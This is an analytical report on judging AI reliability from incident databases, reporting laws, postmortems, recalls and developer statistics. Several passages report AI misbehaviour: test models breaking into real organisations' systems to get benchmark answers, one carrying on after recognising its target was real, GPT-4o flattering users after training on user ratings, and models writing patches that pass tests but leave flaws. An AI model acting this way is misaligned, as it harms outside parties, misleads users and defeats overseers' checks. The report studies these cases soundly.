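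A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, usually as links to news articles. Its editors decide whether an event qualifies and group all the reports about it into one incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that collects news stories automatically. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system contributed to actual harm, and a hazard if the system could have done so but did not. An AI model writes the monitor's summaries, according to a label on the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Both databases are public, but neither is likely to include a failure that no journalist or researcher has written about.

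### Reporting duties in December 2026

Mandatory reporting should catch some of the failures that developers would rather not publish. The main duties differ in almost every respect.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | A yearly summary, starting in January 2027 |
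| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours | Nothing yet, since the law takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay" | Little, unless the company or the Commission comments |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | "Serious incidents" | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases | Little, and the duty has barely begun to apply |
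| US crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles, to the federal road-safety agency | Crashes above a set severity | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for minor ones | Individual reports, with some details withheld |

California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. It defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the same condition applies if someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the values it learned in training. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The California Assembly's analysis explains this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that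 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported deaths or injuries from the July hacks, so the hacks would probably count only if they fit the last category.

California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from public-records requests. State legislators and the governor will receive them, possibly without details that companies consider trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The first public summary is due on January 1, 2027, under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, so there is no official count yet.

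New York's law takes effect on the same day, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Besides its shorter deadline, the version the governor signed in December 2025 had a lower reporting threshold. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that companies would have to notify the state if they reasonably believed that an incident had occurred, whereas California's duty begins only when one definitely has. A lower threshold produces more reports of the same failures, along with some false alarms, so a higher count in New York would not by itself show that more had gone wrong there.

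The EU has separate reporting duties for models and for the systems that people build with them. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The European Commission provides a reporting template and has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

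The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments published in July 2026 postponed most high-risk obligations to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices. *Article 113* does not list the reporting duty among the postponed rules, but it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty will cover few systems until those rules apply.

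Even then, EU counts will have a large gap. Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices must report only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate laws on medical devices cover injuries. So injuries from these devices may never appear in the AI figures.

Reporting under the US crash order is much more open. The road-safety agency publishes the individual reports, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could remove duplicates before counting driverless crashes. Counting the raw records would have overstated the number of incidents by 73%.

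### The European Commission's response

The July disclosures were an early test of the EU's rules. Foo reported for Reuters on July 31, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. In late August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, which Borak (2026) described in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* as its first regulatory move under the AI Act. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had also received a report from OpenAI about the German website, but did not say when OpenAI had filed it.

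In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the hacks, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. By early December, it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to Bloomberg's sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the investigations could open in December or January, and that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

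The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and the hacks happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Developers often test their strongest models with safeguards off, so a broad exemption could keep the incidents that reveal most about what those models can do out of the official record.

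### Reading a count

Two sources can count the same events differently. Anthropic counted three incidents across six test runs. The OECD monitor covers all three in one entry dated September 1, 2026, although the first happened in April. A chart based on the monitor's entry would show one incident in September instead of the three that Anthropic counted between April and July.

Changes in a count over time are also hard to interpret, because the number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

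reported incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million uses in its first year and fails 4 times per million, and one failure in ten becomes a reported incident. That makes 40 incidents. The next year there are 80, which could have happened in any of these ways:

| What changed in the second year | Uses | Failures per million uses | Share reported | Incidents |
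|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use quadrupled and the chatbot improved | 400 million | 2 | 10% | 80 |
| The chatbot got worse | 100 million | 8 | 10% | 80 |
| Journalists paid more attention | 100 million | 4 | 20% | 80 |
| Use and attention grew and the chatbot improved a lot | 400 million | 1 | 20% | 80 |

In the first row, incidents double while the failure rate per use halves. In all four cases, a newspaper could accurately report that incidents had doubled, although the chatbot became less reliable in only one. To tell the cases apart, a reader needs to know how much the chatbot was used and have some idea of how the share of failures reported has changed.

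Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. If the use of AI grew by more than 56% that year and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, incidents per use fell. If that share rose because reporters became more interested in AI failures, the rate fell further.

Changes in reporting rules can suddenly change the number of reported incidents. The US crash-reporting order used to cover almost any contact, but since June 2025 it has had a threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes. A drop in reported minor crashes after that date is evidence of better driving only if someone first removes crashes below the threshold from the earlier data.

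Searching for incidents also raises the count. Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and it encouraged other developers to do the same. A developer that never checks its test records will have fewer incidents to report than one that reviews 141,006 runs, even if its models misbehave more often. Comparing developers by how many incidents they disclose can therefore penalise the most careful one.

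### How much goes unreported

Official incident records can miss most of the problems that occur. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration. More serious problems were less likely to be reported. The finding is old, and Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries from devices, so the 1% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for AI.

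Of the organisations affected by the AI incidents disclosed in July, three are known either to have noticed the intrusion or to have missed it, and only Hugging Face had noticed. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a system relying on victims to report would have missed incidents that were visible in the developer's records.

Legal reporting deadlines, such as the EU's 15 days, start when a company becomes aware of an incident. They limit how long the company can keep a known failure to itself, but not how long it takes to notice one. Such deadlines would not have brought Anthropic's first incident to light any sooner, because it happened in April and Anthropic only identified it on July 24, at least 85 days later.

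Researchers can estimate the number of missing incidents by comparing two lists, a method that ecologists developed for counting wild animals. If one list has A incidents, the other has B, and M appear on both, the estimated total is:

total ≈ A × B / M

Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 are in both. The second database contains a third of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the total is 150. The two databases together contain 90, so 60 incidents would be missing from both.

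The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two databases built from news break this assumption, since a famous failure will be on both and an obscure one on neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Comparing a news database with a government register would work better, but only officials could do it while the register's reports are confidential.

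### What an incident shows about capability

Incidents can reveal what a system does badly. Three Waymo cars drove into the same closed section of highway, which showed that the company's software did not handle closures reliably. The software might still have been able to recognise a closure, since other cars may have avoided them without anyone filing a report.

Like other deployment data, incidents are better evidence that a system has a capability than that it lacks one. In the Hugging Face incident, AI models found and used previously unknown software flaws to reach systems that a company was actively defending. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long, complex cyber operations, and OpenAI took the incident to imply that these abilities also apply in the real world.

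The incident also counts as cheating under NIST's definition, because the models broke in to get a benchmark's answers. But the break-in showed an ability that the benchmark could not have shown, since its designers meant the models to stay inside the test environment.

The incident shows what the models could do with few restrictions, but it is weak evidence of how a released product behaves. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests and switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. The models used a large amount of computing power to get out, and one of them was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The incident also doesn't show how often such an attempt would succeed.

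Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence of hacking skill, because its models used basic techniques against poorly protected systems. They are better evidence of how the models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then wrongly persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers this pattern consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The research model had only one run, and another might have ended differently.

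The choice of denominator changes how alarming these results look. A model gained unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs may never have given a model the opportunity. In five of the six, the model concluded that its target was real, and in four of those five it continued. That 80% is not a fair estimate of how often models continue after recognising a real target. All four runs involved the same model and the same exercise, and Anthropic counted only runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access, which excludes any run in which a model recognised a real system and stopped before breaking in.

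## Using postmortems and records of fixes

Postmortems and records of fixes, such as safety recalls, can help show whether the developer has repaired the faults behind incidents, which a count of incidents does not show. A useful record includes what failed, when the failure began, how someone found it, what caused it, how the developer repaired it, how the developer tested the repair, and whether the failure came back. The last two matter most to a reader judging what a system can do now, because a repair may not work even when the record fully explains the failure.

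### Why one corrected example is not enough

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer about taking two medicines together, and the developer retrains it until it answers that question correctly. The chatbot may have memorized one answer and still be wrong about many other pairs. To test the repair, the developer has to ask about pairs that weren't used in the retraining, and about enough of them to detect the old failure rate. If the chatbot used to fail on one pair in 1,000, the unrepaired chatbot would have about a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 new pairs (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). With 3,000 new pairs, that chance falls to about 5%.

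Software repairs can fail in the same way. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write repairs for six serious and complex security flaws. A repair succeeded only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few repairs succeeded. The models often blocked only some of the known exploits, or added checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Results from six difficult flaws don't establish a success rate for ordinary bugs, but they show why passing a test is weak evidence that a flaw is fixed.

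### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's offline tests of the new model had generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before but had no release test for it, and released the model because users had reacted well.

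The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault. Training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it.

Users noticed the exaggerated flattery soon after the release, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI agreed something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the ratings look good.

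Restoring the old version was a reliable fix because OpenAI already knew how that version behaved. The rollback doesn't show that OpenAI could have made the same improvements without the sycophancy. The postmortem also gives no rate of sycophantic replies for either version, so outsiders can't use it to check whether later models are less sycophantic.

### Anthropic's faults of 2025 and 2026

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse although Anthropic had not changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the servers and software that run the models. From August 5, one fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31.

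Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The fault's small size would also have hidden it. If a benchmark sends one request per task, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, less than half the standard error of an 80% score on 500 tasks. A fault affecting 16% of requests would be much easier to see, but only in a test run at the time on the servers handling customers' requests. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on those servers.

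About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A fault can be rare per request and still reach many people. If it affects 0.8% of messages at random, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of encountering it (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). In this case the errors were clustered, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than average.

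Another of the faults shows how a fix can hide a problem. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, it corrected what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been masking a deeper fault in the same process, and that fault then began to affect users.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode from March and April 2026, caused by three changes to Claude Code and related products.

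| Fault | What users noticed | Began | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o update | Exaggerated flattery | April 24, 2025 | April 29 | 5 |
| Anthropic: requests sent to wrong servers | Worse answers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Anthropic: corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Anthropic: dropped tokens | Worse answers from older models | August 25, 2025 | September 12 | 18 |
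| Anthropic: less reasoning by default | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Anthropic: lost record of earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Anthropic: limit on length of replies | Worse code | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The reduction in reasoning was deliberate. Anthropic had found in tests that it slightly lowered intelligence and greatly shortened waiting time, but the company misjudged which of these mattered more to users. The loss of earlier reasoning was a bug that got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The limit on length had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of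 evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

The repairs of September 2025 may all have held, since the faults of 2026 had different causes and did not affect the infrastructure. But within seven months, users had again noticed a decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. Anthropic responded with broader tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions, more gradual releases, and a rule that more staff should use the public version of the product. It also ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code behind the lost reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This does test a repair, but again on a single known example.

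### Estimating whether failures are becoming rarer

With the times of many failures, a reader can do better than judge repairs one by one. Reliability growth models estimate from the times of successive failures whether a system is improving. One of the simplest is a power law, in which the expected number of failures by time t is:

E[N(t)] = a × tᵇ

Time here should mean the amount of use, such as hours of work or miles driven. If b is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate. If b is below 1, they become less frequent, so the system is improving, and if b is above 1, it is getting worse. With b = 0.5, for example, the total number of failures doubles when total use quadruples.

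For n failures at times t₁ to tₙ during a total of T hours, the standard estimates are:

b = n / Σ ln(T / tᵢ)  and  a = n / Tᵇ

The failure rate at the end of the period is b × n / T. Suppose two coding agents each work for 1,000 hours and delete a user's files six times.

| | Hours at which failures occurred | b | Average failures per 1,000 hours | Rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20, 60, 150, 300, 500, 800 | 0.56 | 6 | 3.4 |
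| Agent B | 200, 500, 700, 850, 940, 980 | 2.07 | 6 | 12.4 |

The averages are identical, but at the end of the period Agent B seems to fail almost four times as often as Agent A. Six failures are too few to be sure of either trend. The limits of a 95% interval are b times the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. This gives 0.20 to 1.09 for Agent A and 0.76 to 4.02 for Agent B. Both intervals include 1, which corresponds to a constant failure rate. With the same estimate of b, Agent A would need at least nine failures for its interval to exclude 1.

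The power law also assumes that a system changes gradually, but a new model or a faulty update can change an AI system's failure rate overnight. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat each retraining or policy change as a repair. They recommend recording the model version with every failure so that engineers can compare failure rates before and after each change.

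### California's disengagement reports

Companies that test self-driving cars in California with a human behind the wheel must report disengagements, which occur when the car or its driver ends autonomous driving because the technology has failed or safety requires it. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) applied growth models to these reports from December 2017 to November 2019. They fitted three formulas from software engineering and a more flexible curve, and adjusted for the miles each car drove.

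| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.08 | 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.12 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.23 | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.59 | constant at 0.6 |

Anyone who looked only at the number of events would conclude that Waymo did worst, although its rate per mile was the lowest.

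Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall, but the evidence for Waymo depends on the method. Pan and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the first analysis, reanalysed the 479 events by month. Waymo's event rate fell by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After the researchers allowed for this, the uncertainty range was from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% rise, so they could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement, but Zoox did not.

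Even a clear trend in disengagements would be poor evidence about the software. Drivers can take over whenever they feel unsafe, so a company with cautious drivers reports more events than one whose drivers wait. A company could also halve its rate by moving its tests from busy streets to quiet ones, and no one could tell from the data, which doesn't include road type or speed. A disengagement also doesn't show that a crash would have followed. Pony AI's large improvement starts from a very unreliable figure, since all its events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day.

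### Waymo's recalls

A safety recall is a better record of a repair, because the manufacturer has to describe the defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can update their software remotely, so it may finish a repair before it files the recall. In December 2025, it recalled software that let cars drive off after stopping for a school bus whose lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), all the affected cars had already received the update.

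Federal investigators are nevertheless examining a January 2026 incident in which Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The repair was meant for cars that stopped and then moved too soon. A car that passes a bus without stopping may have a different fault, so the incident does not prove that the repair failed.

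NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo's driving in freeway construction zones. It lists six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo's cars drove past signs marking a closed ramp in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software to recognise construction zones better, slow down near them and give them priority over other hazards. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and all its driverless cars had the update by June 29. The report contains no test results for the new software.

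The failure recurred in the autumn. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported on November 21 that Waymo had filed two more recalls. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, they covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole fleet. The first concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed before filing. The second concerned closed freeway lanes. The second recall lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury.

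On November 30, the freeway recall still had no fix, and Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways. This will reduce incidents to zero without making the software better at recognising a closed lane. A reader who sees failures stop after a recall should check whether the system is still doing the task.

The new incidents show that the June update did not remove the problem, though it may have made it less frequent. For example, if the cars entered 13 of 1,000 closures before the update and 11 of 5,000 after it, the failure rate would have fallen from 1.3% to 0.2%. Calculating the real rates requires knowing how many closures the cars encountered. A growth model would also be hard to fit to these dates, because the 13 incidents in April and May happened on only three days and so were not independent.

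### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos model to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard and a ledger of the flaws that its models have found in open-source projects. Each ledger entry begins as a hash, a code computed from the details of the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the original entry.

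| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck judged the ledger's results harshly, counting 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, a fixed share of about 4% (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2, while the number of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000.

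In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared these figures with the dashboard and found that VulnCheck had counted only ledger entries marked "fixed". The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, a total of 629, or 12% of all reported flaws.

VulnCheck also misread the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise mostly means that Anthropic cleaned up its list. The repeats still caused problems, because Anthropic had already reported many of them to maintainers.

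The share of flaws fixed depends heavily on how recently Anthropic reported them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%, according to figures recorded at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, the total had risen to 629 known repairs. The share of the May 22 group fixed by then was between 6% and 39%, depending on how many of the later repairs were for flaws in that group. Publishing the share fixed by month of report would show where in this range it falls.

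### Findings and the capacity to repair them

A fix in the ledger requires an AI model to find a real flaw, someone to report it, and a maintainer to repair it. The number of fixes therefore depends on people's time as well as on the model. Models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The number of maintainers did not grow to match. Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws by October, and said the bottleneck was its human capacity to validate findings.

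Suppose a project's maintainers have 100 hours a month for security. Checking a report takes one hour, and repairing a real flaw takes four more. If 95% of the reports are real, a report takes 4.8 hours on average, so the maintainers fix about 20 flaws a month. If only 25% are real, the average falls to two hours, but they fix only about 12.

| Reports received per month | Share fixed if 95% are real | Share fixed if 25% are real |
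|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.6% |

Sending ten times as many reports reduces the share that get fixed by a factor of ten, even if the AI's accuracy stays the same. Making the reports much less accurate reduces that share by less than half. A low share of fixes is therefore weak evidence that the findings are bad.

Volume may not be the whole explanation. Cornelißen runs a smaller AI scanning service that reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and 80% of them have been repaired. That is eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's average of 7.5. Cornelißen credits the checks and proof that accompany each report. But the two sets of projects may differ in staffing, and Anthropic's reports may be newer or harder to act on.

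Maintainers' judgments of the reports they have examined are better evidence about the AI than the number of fixes. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they reviewed only 17% of the total, and their figure includes flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

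The results were much worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to VulnCheck, its maintainer judged that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity, with nine still undecided. So 76% of the reports with a verdict were wrong. VulnCheck links the curl reports to a newer scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so this result does not directly contradict the firms' 94.2%, and curl is only one project. Asking maintainers to judge a random sample of reports from all 680 projects would show how accurate the AI is without waiting for repairs to be finished.

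## Judging how far to trust a developer's figures

Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, Waymo's crash rates and OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour all come from companies with a product to sell. A company can mislead readers without publishing a false number, because it decides what to measure, how to count it and whether to release the result. Readers can estimate how much some of these choices matter and give more weight to figures that a company with bad results would struggle to produce.

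### The choices behind a figure

Suppose a coding agent attempts 1,000 jobs in three months. Users accept the code from 600 jobs, the code from 450 passes its tests, and the code from 300 is still in use a month later. The developer can truthfully report a success rate of 60%, 45% or 30%. If it leaves out 200 jobs that users abandoned within a minute, the acceptance rate rises to 75% (600 / 800). It could also report only the best month, or only customers with expert staff. Readers can't tell what the 75% measures unless the developer also publishes its definition of success and the number of jobs it excluded.

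The developer may also use its own model as the grader. Suppose the grader approves 95% of successful jobs but also 20% of failed ones. If half the jobs really succeed, the developer will report a success rate of 57.5%. Anyone who knows how often the grader approves successes (s) and failures (f) can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here that gives (57.5 − 20) / (95 − 20), or 50%. To estimate s and f, people have to check a random sample of the graded jobs. The correction is even more important when a company's model grades competitors' models as well as its own, as in Sheahan and Carroll's comparison.

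The smaller a survey is, the more each decision about how to count an answer affects the result. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one such answer would change the result by five percentage points. METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, but accepted that the risk was very low on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests.

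### What silence implies

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper in 1981 that explains why companies might reveal even mediocre results. Suppose ten developers know their own success rates, which are 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. If none publishes, buyers expect the average, 55%, from each. The five developers with higher rates therefore gain by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 30% from the other five, so the developers at 40% and 50% publish too. This continues until only the developer at 10% is silent, and buyers can infer its rate from its silence.

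The argument assumes that every developer has the figure and buyers know it, that publishing is free, that nobody can publish a false figure, and that buyers notice what is missing. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when some companies have no data and outsiders can't tell which ones. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each developer has a chance q of having no data. A developer with data publishes only if its rate is higher than the rate buyers expect from a silent company, t. The silent companies are those without data, whose average rate is 50%, and those hiding rates below t, whose average is t/2. So:

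t = [q × ½ + (1 − q) × t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q) × t]

The solution is t = √q / (1 + √q). If a quarter of developers have no data, t is 33%. Half of all developers then stay silent, and half of the silent ones are hiding a bad result. A developer with a success rate of 10% benefits from staying silent, because buyers then expect a rate of 33%. Even if only 1% of developers have no data, developers with rates below 9% still benefit from withholding their results.

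Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the cost of disclosure can also explain silence. Suppose every developer has data, but publishing it costs as much as a developer would gain if buyers raised their estimate by 15 points. With the same even spread of rates, only developers above 30% publish, and buyers expect 15% from the rest. A developer at 25% stays silent even though buyers underestimate it, because publishing would raise their estimate by only 10 points.

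Developers often leave out deployment figures because they don't have them or have other reasons not to publish them. Anthropic, for example, can't see whether people keep using the code that Claude Code writes, so the lack of a published figure is little evidence either way. Publishing failure rates may also help competitors or people who want to sue. Missing data is therefore weak evidence of bad results unless the developer clearly has the figure and could publish it with little downside.

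Sometimes readers can tell that a company has a figure it hasn't published. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks had doubled, which it could not have calculated without knowing the rates before and after. It may have left them out because they were commercially sensitive or because they were unimpressive. Similarly, every operator of driverless cars knows its mileage, so an operator that doesn't publish it can't claim to have no data, though it may fear that a small total would produce a misleading crash rate.

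Many developers disclose little about how their models are used. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their models. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the 2025 edition added questions about usage data and included new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The use and impact of models after release were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, along with training data and computing power. A high score means only that a company disclosed information, not that the information was accurate or the results good.

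### What makes a figure more credible

A company that fixes its prediction and method in advance cannot choose the most flattering result afterwards. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is better than the old one, and a study finds an improvement 80% of the time if the model is better and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the developer runs one study and would have published any result, finding an improvement should raise the reader's estimate to 80%. If it runs five studies and publishes only the best, the estimate should rise only to about 60%, because even if the model is no better, there is a 67% chance that at least one study finds an improvement (1 − 0.8⁵). OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release, which is how readers know that the forecasts' advantage over the company's usual test was not statistically significant.

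Public data lets others test whether a conclusion depends on the method. California publishes its disengagement reports, so Pan and colleagues could reanalyse them and show that Waymo's apparent improvement might be due to chance. Waymo also makes its crash data public. But a reanalysis can't detect records a company left out, so public data is most convincing when an independent source, such as police reports, covers some of the same events.

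Penalties can deter developers from leaving damaging facts out of their reports. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. According to the US Department of Justice, the company admitted in 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

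California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the expected penalty for a false statement is at most $100,000, which is a small sum for a large developer. The rule doesn't cover ordinary claims about how often a coding agent succeeds, although general advertising laws may.

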